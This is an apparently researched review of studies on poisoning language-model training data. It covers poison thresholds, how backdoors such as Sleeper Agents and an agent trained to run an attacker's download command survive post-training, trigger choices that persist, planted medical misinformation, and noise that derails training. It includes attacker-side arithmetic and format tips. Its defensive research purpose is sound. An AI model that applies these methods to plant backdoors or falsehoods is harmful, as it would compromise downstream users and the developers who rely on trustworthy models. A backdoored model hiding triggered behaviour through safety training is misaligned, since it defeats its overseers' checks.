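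Other choices mattered more than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate on GPT-3.5, which sets how far each batch moves the weights, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% ranged from 20 at the highest rate to 90 at the lowest. The order of the data also mattered when they fine-tuned Llama. The effect of poison concentrated at the start mostly wore off, while poison at the end worked if there were at least 100 examples and the learning rate had not fallen close to zero by then. An outside attacker seldom knows these settings, and a defender should not assume that a threshold measured in one pipeline applies to another.

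### Why the number might stay constant

One possible explanation is that the number of separate weight adjustments made on poisoned data matters more than the amount of poison. In the Pythia runs, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when Souly and colleagues packed many of them into each batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data, but they leave the question for further work. If they are right, corpus size should matter little. Most of 250 documents scattered through a large corpus fall into different batches, so they contribute to roughly 250 adjustments however many clean batches come in between.

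The trigger's rarity probably also helps the attacker. Clean documents almost never contain it, so they do little to teach the model a different response. A planted falsehood about a well-known company, however, has to compete with everything else in the corpus about that company. The 250-document result is therefore a poor guide to how many documents an attacker would need to plant a falsehood.

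Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical account. They analyse a very simple classifier with one artificial neuron, trained on data in which an attacker has added a trigger to a fraction π of one class. The trigger has a strength α, meaning how far it shifts the input. They derive how strong the trigger must be for the attack to succeed:

- If the classifier can only reweight fixed features of the data, α must grow in proportion to π^(−1/2).
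- If it can learn new features, as modern networks do, α need only grow in proportion to π^(−1/4).

If the poisoned fraction falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must become ten times as strong in a network with fixed features. In a network that learns features, it must become only about three times as strong, because the network can build a detector for the trigger. Experiments with small networks on standard image collections showed the same advantage for feature learning.

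Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism consistent with the language-model results. It helps explain why dilution hurts the attacker less than one might expect. But under their formula, an attacker whose trigger stays equally strong must still poison a fixed fraction of the training data rather than a fixed number of documents. For the same 250 documents to work in the 260-billion-token corpus as in the 12-billion-token one, the trigger would have to be about 2.2 times as strong, and Souly and colleagues did not strengthen theirs. The theory therefore explains only part of the finding, and it is unclear what "strength" would mean for a phrase in a text.

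### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Larger models generally learn more from each example, which might cancel out the dilution from their larger corpora. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models of different sizes on poisoned data. In most model families, larger models picked up harmful behaviour more readily than smaller ones, but Google's Gemma-2 family showed the opposite trend. The researchers found no strong evidence that the effect of size faded at lower poisoning rates.

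Evidence from pretraining is less consistent. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the backdoor that repeats the prompt, but they saw no clear pattern for their other attacks. The 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues also shows no obvious effect of model size. Quadrupling the clean text for a model of fixed size hardly changed their result. So if larger models were much easier to poison, one would expect the 13-billion-parameter model to acquire the backdoor after noticeably fewer documents than the smallest model, but it did not. With only three seeds per setting, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

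The difference between "no harder" and "easier" matters little to a defender, because in either case a model's size does not protect it from this kind of backdoor over the range researchers have tested. A larger corpus also gives the attacker more places to put 250 documents.

### When the share of poison matters

Later work has mostly tested the finding in fine-tuning, which costs far less than pretraining. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently. Their backdoor made a software agent carry out an extra, hidden action. It never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data, and it commonly worked from about 1,000. The poisoned share of the data did not predict whether the backdoor would work. This supports the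 main claim, although the number of clean examples varied only fourfold, and the threshold was about ten times the one for language switching on GPT-3.5.

The share did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. The model learned from the clean examples when to behave normally, which helps an attacker avoid detection. Chance also affected the results near the threshold, where the attack success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four runs that differed only in their random seed.

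Some attacks seem to depend on the share of the training data that is poisoned. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a hidden bias in favour of a chosen subject, and found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This may be because the attack had no rare trigger. The poisoned examples were answers to everyday requests, so clean answers to similar requests would pull the model back towards its normal behaviour.

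*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites two other cases in which clean data weakened an attack. In one, poisoning less than about 5% of a set of human preferences failed to produce a backdoor that worked for harmful requests in general. In the other, a model picked up a trait by training on text from a second model that had the trait, but the effect almost vanished when a quarter of the text came from a model without it.

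In Clarke and colleagues' own experiments, clean data could make a backdoor stronger. They told one model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. None of the lists contained a German word. A second model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the fine-tuning data, the second model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never when it did not.

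Their explanation is that the poisoned data alone does not show what the German goes with. It might go with the name or with the task of writing lists, since both appear in every example. The ordinary lists rule out the task. They express this in a simple statistical model, in which L is the strength of the backdoor:

L = 1 ÷ [1 + c/P + c/(a + qC)]

P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%. With only 500 poisoned examples, L cannot exceed 25%, no matter how much clean data there is.

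The formula leaves out some of the experiment's results. The model began to learn the backdoor at about 500 poisoned examples, and adding more clean data eventually weakened the effect, once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. That is hard to reconcile with the pretraining result, where 250 documents were enough although most batches must have contained no poison. The difference may come from the behaviour the backdoor triggers or from the stage of training, and no experiment has yet compared the two directly.

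Defenders should avoid testing a suspicious set of examples in isolation, because it may look harmless until someone mixes it with similar clean data.

### How far the result can be stretched

The 250-document figure applies to one simple behaviour, and harder ones may need much more poison. In fine-tuning experiments in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the trigger was one to ten strings, all of which had to be present. With ten strings, most runs had not learned the rule after 10,000 examples. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2,500 documents made an agent run a harmful command on only 1.4% of test prompts, though the researchers measured this after post-training and in a single run.

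The experiments are also limited in scale. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, which also train on more text relative to their size. At 20 tokens per parameter, the larger Olmo 3 model would train on 640 billion tokens, but Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion. Souly and colleagues trained on at most 40 tokens per parameter, so they did not test a small number of poisoned documents against such a large excess of clean ones.

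They also did not put their 72 models through realistic post-training. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the language-switching backdoor almost disappeared. That training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor might not think to do this. Still, an attacker must do more than plant a backdoor in a pretrained model.

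### From documents learned to documents published

The experiments counted documents that the model actually trained on. Souly and colleagues put theirs straight into the training data, but an outside attacker loses some to crawlers that miss them and filters that discard them. A rough estimate of how many the attacker must publish is:

documents to publish = documents the model must learn from ÷ share that survives

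An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to survive must plant 2,500 if one in ten survives, or 25,000 if one in a hundred does. The earlier figure of about 190,000 attempts for comments on random web pages comes from the same calculation.

These figures are averages. An attacker who publishes 2,500 documents, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of entering the corpus, will get fewer than 250 in about half the time, and would need to publish roughly 2,800 to be 95% sure of getting 250 in. In practice the chances are not independent, because documents written to the same pattern tend to pass or fail a filter together. A campaign may therefore get nearly all of its poisoned documents into the corpus or almost none.

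The kind of text also matters. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a perplexity filter might catch gibberish, which the 250 documents contained. An attacker who wrote readable documents might lose fewer to filtering, but would be planting a different behaviour, which might require more documents.

A defender can apply the same calculation to each row of the table of entry points. For pretraining, 250 surviving documents is a sensible planning figure, but it is only the lowest number known to work, and fewer might also work. For a fine-tuning set the figure should be much lower, perhaps 20 to 100 examples, because that was enough in some of the tests on GPT-3.5 and one contractor could supply that many in a day. These estimates are best recorded as numbers of documents rather than percentages, because a filter that removes 99% of an attacker's documents still leaves 500 if the attacker published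 50,000.

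## Judging whether a backdoor survives into the finished product

An attacker who gets enough poisoned documents into a corpus has only affected the pretrained model, which few people use. The developer then turns that model into an assistant or agent through post-training, which changes the weights again. Post-training sometimes removes a backdoor, but whether it does seems to depend on what the attacker planted and how.

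### Why more training might not remove a backdoor

Clean post-training data almost never contains the trigger, so no example corrects the planted behaviour directly. But the backdoor shares its weights with everything else the model has learned, so training on other things can damage it by accident. For one small adjustment of the weights, the effect is roughly:

change in backdoor loss ≈ −η × (g_clean · g_backdoor)

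The backdoor loss measures how far the model is from producing the planted behaviour, so the backdoor weakens as this loss rises. η is the learning rate. The gradients g_clean and g_backdoor show how each weight affects the loss on the clean data and on the planted behaviour. Their dot product is found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the dot product is negative, barely changes it if the product is close to zero, and strengthens it if the product is positive.

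Suppose a backdoor makes a chatbot help with fraud whenever a trigger phrase appears. Post-training usually includes many examples of refusing such requests, and a model that learns to refuse in general may also refuse when the phrase is present. Post-training is less likely to remove a backdoor that produces gibberish. The model already writes coherently when the phrase is absent, so training it on clean examples of coherent writing changes little.

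The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this pattern. After clean post-training, their gibberish backdoor still worked on up to 100% of prompts, while the backdoor for harmful requests caused no measurable increase in unsafe answers. The trigger for harmful requests did still often make the model produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspected that their models, which had relatively little pretraining, were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. Safety training may therefore only partly explain why unsafe answers did not increase.

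More pretraining on clean text can also weaken a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues took models that switched to German almost every time they saw the trigger, and trained them on at least 1,700 more batches of clean data. The backdoor slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. One model lost its backdoor faster than another at first but had more of it left after 3,000 batches. A high success rate just after poisoning therefore doesn't reliably show how long a backdoor will last.

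### The "sleeper agents" experiment

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained backdoors into models, then gave the models ordinary safety training on clean data, and found that the backdoors remained. The backdoors were more likely to remain in larger models.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Their experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor that a model already has, but not that an outsider could plant a lasting one by publishing web pages. Zhang and colleagues made this objection in 2024 and noted that their own backdoor for harmful requests, planted during pretraining, had not survived.

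### An agent backdoor planted in pretraining

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* followed a backdoor from web text to a working agent. The researchers trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens in the main runs, or about 500,000 short documents, judging by the counts given for the smaller runs.

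They then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. Post-training used clean data and followed the three steps of the Olmo 3 recipe: about 144,000 examples, 9,369 preference pairs and 200 command-line tasks with automatic rewards. The planted behaviour was to write a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. Since the attacker can replace the script at any time, a single planted command could serve many purposes.

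The researchers tried two triggers. One was a file path containing a particular company's name, which might appear in a genuine request from someone at that company. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. They tested each trigger on about 1,000 new prompts, sampling 32 responses to each, and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one response contained the command.

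The 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was the ordinary path and on 10.5% when it was the rare string. These figures are averages over three training runs, which ranged from 87.9% to 96.7% for the path and from 3.8% to 20.0% for the string.

No step of post-training removed the backdoor. On the ordinary path, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after training on examples, 91.3% after preferences and 92.7% after rewards. Before post-training it averaged only 30.2%, and varied from 1.3% to 85.0% between runs, because the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. The model learned that format from the examples, and the backdoor then became much more reliable. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore underestimate the risk.

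The poison's format made a large difference. Poison written as sample conversations gave only 3.2% with the ordinary path and 0.0% with the rare string. The successful poison was ordinary technical prose that presented the link between trigger and command as a fact. The researchers suggest that the model learned this link as a fact, and that post-training taught it to use a terminal without correcting the link. They did not test this explanation separately.

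The backdoor was also hard to notice. Models trained without poison never produced the command. Without the trigger, the finished poisoned agents produced it in at most 0.06% of tries, and never on a standard set of 300 command-line requests. After pretraining, poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and clean models of the same size averaged 58.3%.

However, the two triggers appeared in different tasks. The ordinary path appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script can be a sensible response. The rare string appeared in other everyday jobs, such as checking files or logs, and never in requests to download or install anything. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the tasks. The reported controls also don't include the same setup requests with an unrelated path, so it is unclear how much the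 agent was reacting to the company's name and how much to the kind of request.

### What "one success in 32 tries" means

A backdoor that seldom works can still get a high score if each prompt allows 32 tries. If every try has the same independent chance p of success, then:

P(at least one success in 32 tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^32

For a 1% chance per try, this gives 1 − 0.99^32 ≈ 0.275, or a little over 27%. The paper's appendix also reports the share of individual tries that succeeded:

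| Model size (parameters) | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Prompts with at least one success in 32 | Successful tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Ordinary path | About 500,000 | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | About 500,000 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary path | About 500,000 | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | About 500,000 | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Ordinary path | About 500,000 | 13.1% | 0.7% |
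| 0.6 billion | Rare string | About 500,000 | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 2,500 (one run) | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The largest model therefore ran the attacker's command about half the time when given the ordinary path, and about one time in 55 when given the rare string.

The formula also shows that the success rate varied between prompts. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance per try, about 44% of prompts would have at least one success in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. The rare string must have worked fairly often on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest. An attacker who could find out which prompts worked might do much better than the average.

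The share of successful tries is the right measure of the risk to one user in one session, but for a company whose agents meet the trigger many times, the number of triggered sessions matters more. If real sessions resembled the test prompts, a rate of 0.07% per try would produce about seven malicious commands in 10,000 triggered sessions. The attacker may need only one of them, though a command can still fail if the agent has no internet access or must ask a person for approval.

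### Smaller amounts of poison

The researchers trained only one model for each smaller amount of poison, so chance could have affected these results substantially. In the 4-billion-parameter models with the rare string, the backdoor worked on 0.8% of prompts with 50,000 poisoned documents and on 1.4% with 2,500. Less poison probably doesn't work better. The 1.4% reflects success on about 14 of 1,000 prompts, and in about 22 of 32,000 tries. The command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was probably real, but the exact rate means little.

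The results were too erratic to fit a reliable curve. In another run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8% with the rare string. A model of the same size averaged only 4.0% when trained on 100 billion tokens with about ten times as many poisoned documents.

With 250 documents, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor, the agent backdoor had a success rate of 0.0% in all five runs. The agent documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each compared with 1,680, but the backdoor was still barely detectable with 2,500 of them, which contain roughly as many tokens as the 250 gibberish documents. Either the agent's behaviour is harder to learn, or post-training removed more of the backdoor when there was less poison to begin with. Success was almost zero before post-training too, but the pretrained model could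 not yet act as an agent, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Clean preference training that removed a backdoor

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, got nearly the opposite result. They started with four ordinary pretrained models of 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters and planted the backdoor in the first step of post-training. Of the 24,500 examples in that step, 4,500 showed the model refusing harmful requests. They changed up to 4% of those refusals, or 180 examples, so that the model complied when a particular phrase was present. When they changed 2%, the backdoor worked on more than 90% of prompts containing the phrase.

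They then continued training on clean preference data, using two common methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses the pairs to train a separate reward model, then trains the main model to produce answers that score highly on it. After either method, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero for every model.

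Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated, because poisoning both stages worked better than poisoning one. With the smallest model and DPO, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs gave a success rate of 92.8%, while poisoning 1% of the pairs and 0.5% of the refusal examples gave 100%. With PPO, the trigger made the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers more harmful only when both stages were poisoned. The smallest model trained with PPO resisted this combined attack even when 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned.

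A developer who tests each dataset separately could therefore miss a combination that works. But these experiments don't show that a removed backdoor can come back. The poisoned preference training came directly after the poisoned examples, so it may have protected a backdoor that clean training would have erased. In a further experiment, Sanderson and colleagues put clean DPO between the poisoned examples and poisoned PPO, and the backdoor did not return. This suggests that clean DPO had removed most of the backdoor, or at least hidden it too well for this attack to revive.

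### Repeated fine-tuning by later users

A company that downloads a model often fine-tunes it several times for its own work. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested whether a backdoor survives this. They used three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a backdoor that made the model refuse to answer when asked to classify text as positive or negative. They fine-tuned each model on clean data for the same task, then on mathematics and programming, with some of the original task's clean data mixed in.

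A simple trigger made of rare words mostly stopped working. In the 1-billion-parameter model, its success rate fell from 87% to 4% after the first round and 2% after the second. In the largest model, the rate fell from 46% to zero, but in the smallest it was still 70% after the first round.

Cui and colleagues then searched for triggers that would last. They chose words for which the gradients of the planted behaviour and the clean task pointed in nearly the same direction, so that training on the task would also reinforce the backdoor. In one comparison, the cosine similarity between the gradients (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.60 for the chosen trigger and 0.20 for a simple one. In all three models, the chosen triggers worked 100% of the time at first and 99% to 100% of the time after both rounds.

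Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more when it also reduced accuracy on the original task. When Cui and colleagues left that task's data out of the second round, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model fell to 67%, and accuracy on the task fell to about 81%. When they included the data, accuracy was about 88% and the backdoor worked every time. A user who tries to preserve a model's abilities may therefore also preserve the backdoor.

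This attack requires more access than web poisoning. The attacker trains the model before releasing it and can use its weights to choose the trigger. Someone who only publishes documents cannot calculate the gradients of a model that doesn't exist yet. They might try an existing open model as a stand-in, but Cui and colleagues did not test that.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | How the backdoor got in | Planted behaviour | Later clean training | Result |
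|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining text | Gibberish | Examples and preferences | Survived |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining text | Complying with harmful requests | Examples and preferences | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Pretraining text | Running a fixed command | Examples, preferences and rewards | Survived, strongly with an ordinary path |
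| Sanderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning examples | Complying with harmful requests | Preferences | Near zero |
| Cui and colleagues | Training by the attacker before release | Refusing to answer | Repeated fine-tuning on several tasks | Simple triggers mostly faded; optimised ones survived |

Whether a backdoor survives most likely depends on whether post-training opposes the planted behaviour. Zhang and colleagues, Sanderson and colleagues, and the agent researchers all used preference data from HH-RLHF, a public collection that teaches models to avoid harmful answers. In two of the experiments, a backdoor for complying with harmful requests did not survive training that included this data. In the agent experiment, preference training on it had almost no effect on the planted command. The data concerns conversations, so it provided little training signal to change which commands the model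 writes.

The amount of poison probably also matters. Sanderson and colleagues planted their backdoor using at most a few hundred examples just before the clean stage, while the agent researchers spread about 500,000 documents through the whole of pretraining. Sanderson and colleagues also used a learning rate five times as high in DPO and batches one eighth the size, so their clean training may have changed the weights more.

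Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measured success. Sanderson and colleagues used 250 test prompts and did not give the model 32 tries at each. A backdoor with a 1% chance of working per try would succeed on only two or three of those prompts, yet it could score about 27% on the agent researchers' measure, which counts a success if any of 32 tries works. Different measures cannot explain the whole gap, though, because the agent with the ordinary path succeeded in half of its individual tries.

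Hubinger and colleagues' result is harder to fit into this ranking, since their backdoors survived safety training meant to remove bad behaviour. The backdoors may have survived because they used far more malicious data than Sanderson and colleagues did. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time in the same model, so the ranking is a judgement rather than a measured result.

A defender is safest assuming that post-training will not remove a backdoor unless it directly trains against the planted behaviour. Using the best-checked data last also makes sense, because no later stage can undo poisoning that happens in the final one.

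### What nobody has tested

The largest agent in these experiments had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. The attack's success rose with model size, and the researchers expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable. But all three sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest agent and only 25 for the largest. Large models such as Olmo 3 are trained on well over 150 tokens per parameter. They are therefore closer to the largest agent in size but to the smallest in tokens per parameter, and it is unclear which matters more.

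Commercial post-training is probably also much more extensive. The agent researchers used roughly one fifteenth as many examples and preference pairs as Olmo 3's developers did. They also left out midtraining. That stage might weaken a backdoor by adding many clean batches of selected data, or it might strengthen the backdoor if some of the poisoned data is good enough to be selected.

It is also unknown whether more complicated behaviours would last. The agent only had to reproduce one fixed command. A more worrying backdoor might make a coding agent insert a different, subtle flaw into each program it edits. The agent would then have to understand each program and choose a flaw that fits. Post-training might disrupt this behaviour more easily, or a more capable model might learn it better.

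Zhang and colleagues propose that a developer could test whether backdoors survive by putting harmless ones into its own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and checking which still work in the finished model. The test would be simple, unlike an audit for an unknown backdoor, because the developer would already know every trigger.

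## Judging whether poison can spread falsehoods or lower overall quality

A backdoor is of limited use for driving away a rival's customers, because ordinary customers will seldom type the trigger. An attacker with that goal would want the model to give false answers about a subject people ask about, or to get worse at everything. The 250-document result doesn't settle whether poisoning can do either, because in both cases the poison has to compete with clean text.

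Pretraining pushes a model to predict each continuation about as often as it occurs in the corpus. If F documents complete a statement falsely and T complete it truthfully, the model should end up with roughly:

P(false completion) ≈ F ÷ (F + T)

For a rare trigger, T is close to zero, so a small F can outweigh it. For a fact about a well-known subject, T may be in the hundreds of thousands. To make a model worse at everything, the attacker would need a large F in almost every context. The formula simplifies by treating all documents as equally persuasive and ignoring post-training, but it explains most of the results below.

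### A test with medical misinformation

The best-known experiment on planted falsehoods comes from New York University. For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) put AI-written medical misinformation into the Pile, a public training corpus, and trained models on the result. In one attack, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with false claims about vaccines, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. The attack used 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. These figures come from a passage of the paper quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*.

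The claim in that article's headline that "the whole thing becomes compromised" is an exaggeration. For a clean model that gave harmful answers to 20 questions in 100, a 4.8% rise would bring that to about 21 if the rise is relative, or about 25 if it is in percentage points. The experiment was also far from commercial scale. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 100 billion tokens suit a model with about 5 billion parameters.

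Alber and colleagues also tested larger amounts of misinformation. According to the Ars Technica report *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, the corpus mentioned each of their 60 medical topics more than 200,000 times on average, so replacing 0.5% of the mentions of one topic meant altering about 1,000 passages. Models trained on this much misinformation also gave more harmful answers about medical topics that the attack had not targeted. This broader damage might suit a saboteur who wants doctors to stop trusting a product.

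NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, reports that standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the poisoned models. The team therefore proposed checking each answer against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but that figure does not measure how often it rejects correct answers. The method also leaves the falsehood in the model's weights and needs a reliable database to compare answers with. Medicine has such databases, but there is probably nothing similar for the reliability of a company's new product.

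The medical review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes prompt injection through retrieved documents as "often more pressing than data poisoning" for systems that look things up.

### Why obscure subjects are easier to corrupt

Suppose an attacker gets 2,000 documents making a false claim into a corpus. They make up 1% of the documents on that subject if 200,000 others state the truth, but 91% if only 200 do.

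Some factual questions are answered in very few documents. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions with rare keywords, and had a language model judge whether each document supported the correct answer. For questions on medical genetics, an average of 2.8 matching documents per question supported the answer and 0.23 contradicted it. Most of the others were on the subject but did not settle the question. If those were all the documents on a point, three false ones would outnumber the true ones.

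The same applies to languages with little text on the web, which Graf and colleagues expect to be easier to saturate with poison. It probably also applies to a small manufacturer or a product that came out last month. But fewer people ask about these subjects, so poisoning them would do less harm to anyone other than the firm concerned.

Opinions may be easier to shift than facts, even when the subject is well known. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, clean models favoured each company in a pair about half the time, so the poison only had to shift a nearly even preference. A false claim about a company's headquarters would have to outweigh a large body of text that consistently gives the correct location.

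### Whether the number or the share of false documents matters

Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can estimate how many of its training tokens were poisoned. The table compares two of their models, with shifts in percentage points relative to a clean model of the same size.

| Model size (parameters) | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift after |
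|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |

Before tuning, similar numbers of poisoned tokens produced similar shifts, although their shares of the training data differed by a factor of ten. This resembles the finding for backdoors in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. But the larger model may have learned more from each example, and the experiment was not designed to separate these explanations.

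After tuning on clean conversations, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The poison's format also mattered. When Graf and colleagues removed its question and answer labels, the largest model shifted by 18.2 points before tuning but showed no measurable shift afterwards. However, the beliefs that Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted in 2024 outlasted post-training. Their study used more poison and different post-training, so the two results may not conflict, but an attacker cannot rely on a planted belief to last.

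If the effect depends on the number of poisoned articles, the 2,000 in the vaccine experiment might have a similar effect in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. If it depends on their share of the corpus, the attacker would need 300,000 articles, which would cost about $750 to write at the same price. The attacker would have to publish 3 million if one in ten survived the filters. Getting the articles into the corpus would probably cost far more than writing them.

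### Random noise

Researchers who study general degradation mostly measure the loss on clean text, which is the logarithm of the perplexity described earlier. A higher loss means worse predictions.

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small models with 124 million parameters on web text mixed with random tokens. The loss rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. Average accuracy on four text-classification tasks was 71.2% for the model trained without noise and 71.3% for the one trained with 20% noise.

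If a fraction α of the corpus is noise, training minimises:

total loss = (1 − α) × loss on clean text + α × loss on noise

Random tokens look nothing like prose, so a large enough model can learn to handle the two separately, and what it learns from the noise barely affects its predictions on other text. Mohri and colleagues prove a version of this for a very simple linear model. The model's extra error depends only on the patterns it lacks the capacity to represent, so the error disappears once the model has enough capacity.

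Their experiments with language models fit the theory. They started with 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text and added as much as eight times that amount of junk, made by shuffling the words within each document. A model with 15 million parameters did worse with any amount of junk. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with the junk than without it, except at the highest dose, where it was still improving when they stopped training. Shuffled documents still contain some information, because related words such as "France" and "Paris" remain in the same document.

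But the larger model needed about 11 billion tokens of training to overtake the one without junk. Junk therefore wastes compute, which a developer with a fixed budget would still notice. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of Common Crawl would beat training on a standard filtered version only at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times what they estimate the largest current pretraining runs use.

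### Noise that makes training fail

Noise can do much more damage if it makes training diverge, meaning the loss climbs and does not recover. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, tested this in models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, running each setting with 20 random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous best for at least 600 steps. None of the runs on clean data diverged.

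Noise drawn from only a few tokens made training diverge more often than noise drawn from the whole vocabulary, which may be why Ru and colleagues saw no divergence. Larger models diverged more often, and the number of layers mattered more than their width. In the worst case, a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 3 of 20 runs (15%) when noise made up 5% of the tokens.

This is the strongest evidence that bad data could ruin a training run, but an outside attacker would find it hard to reproduce. Zhang, Garg and colleagues inserted noise throughout otherwise clean documents, whereas an outsider can mostly just add documents or fragments. Someone with write access to the prepared corpus could insert noise the same way. The models also lacked a common stabilising technique that limits the size of some internal values, so models that use it may be more resistant.

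Zhang, Garg and colleagues measured the attention logits, the scores that determine how much weight a model gives each earlier token. Where noise caused failures, the largest score exceeded about 1,800 early in training, compared with about 4,000 where an excessive learning rate caused them. A developer can use this difference to decide whether to examine the data or the training settings.

### Poor text late in training

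Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, took four finished models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters and trained them further on about 1.2 million tokens of tweets. They defined junk as short tweets that were very popular, and compared them with long tweets that nobody had liked or shared. After another round of instruction tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model had these scores on a test of school science questions:

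| Share of junk | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 |
| 20% | 71.2 |
| 50% | 69.3 |
| 80% | 64.1 |
| 100% | 57.2 |

The original model had scored 77.2, so even the long tweets did some harm. Further clean training recovered only part of the loss. The result depended on the definition of junk. When Xing and colleagues sorted tweets by the quality of their content instead, the model scored 77.6 with 80% junk and 76.6 with none.

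Most of the damage appeared only when junk made up more than half of the data in this last stage. Someone who publishes web pages usually can't supply that large a share, but a contractor who provides most of the text for an update might, though an ordinary test of the updated model would show a 15-point drop.

### Model collapse

Model collapse can occur when developers train a model on text from an earlier model, train the next on that model's output, and so on. Ru and colleagues cite work by Shumailov and colleagues (2024) in which this repeated training badly damaged the models. Rare material disappears first. Suppose an expression occurs in one sentence in a million, and each new model trains on a million sentences from the last. The chance that none of those sentences contains the expression is:

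(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

Once the expression is gone, later models have no way to learn it, so each generation knows less about unusual things.

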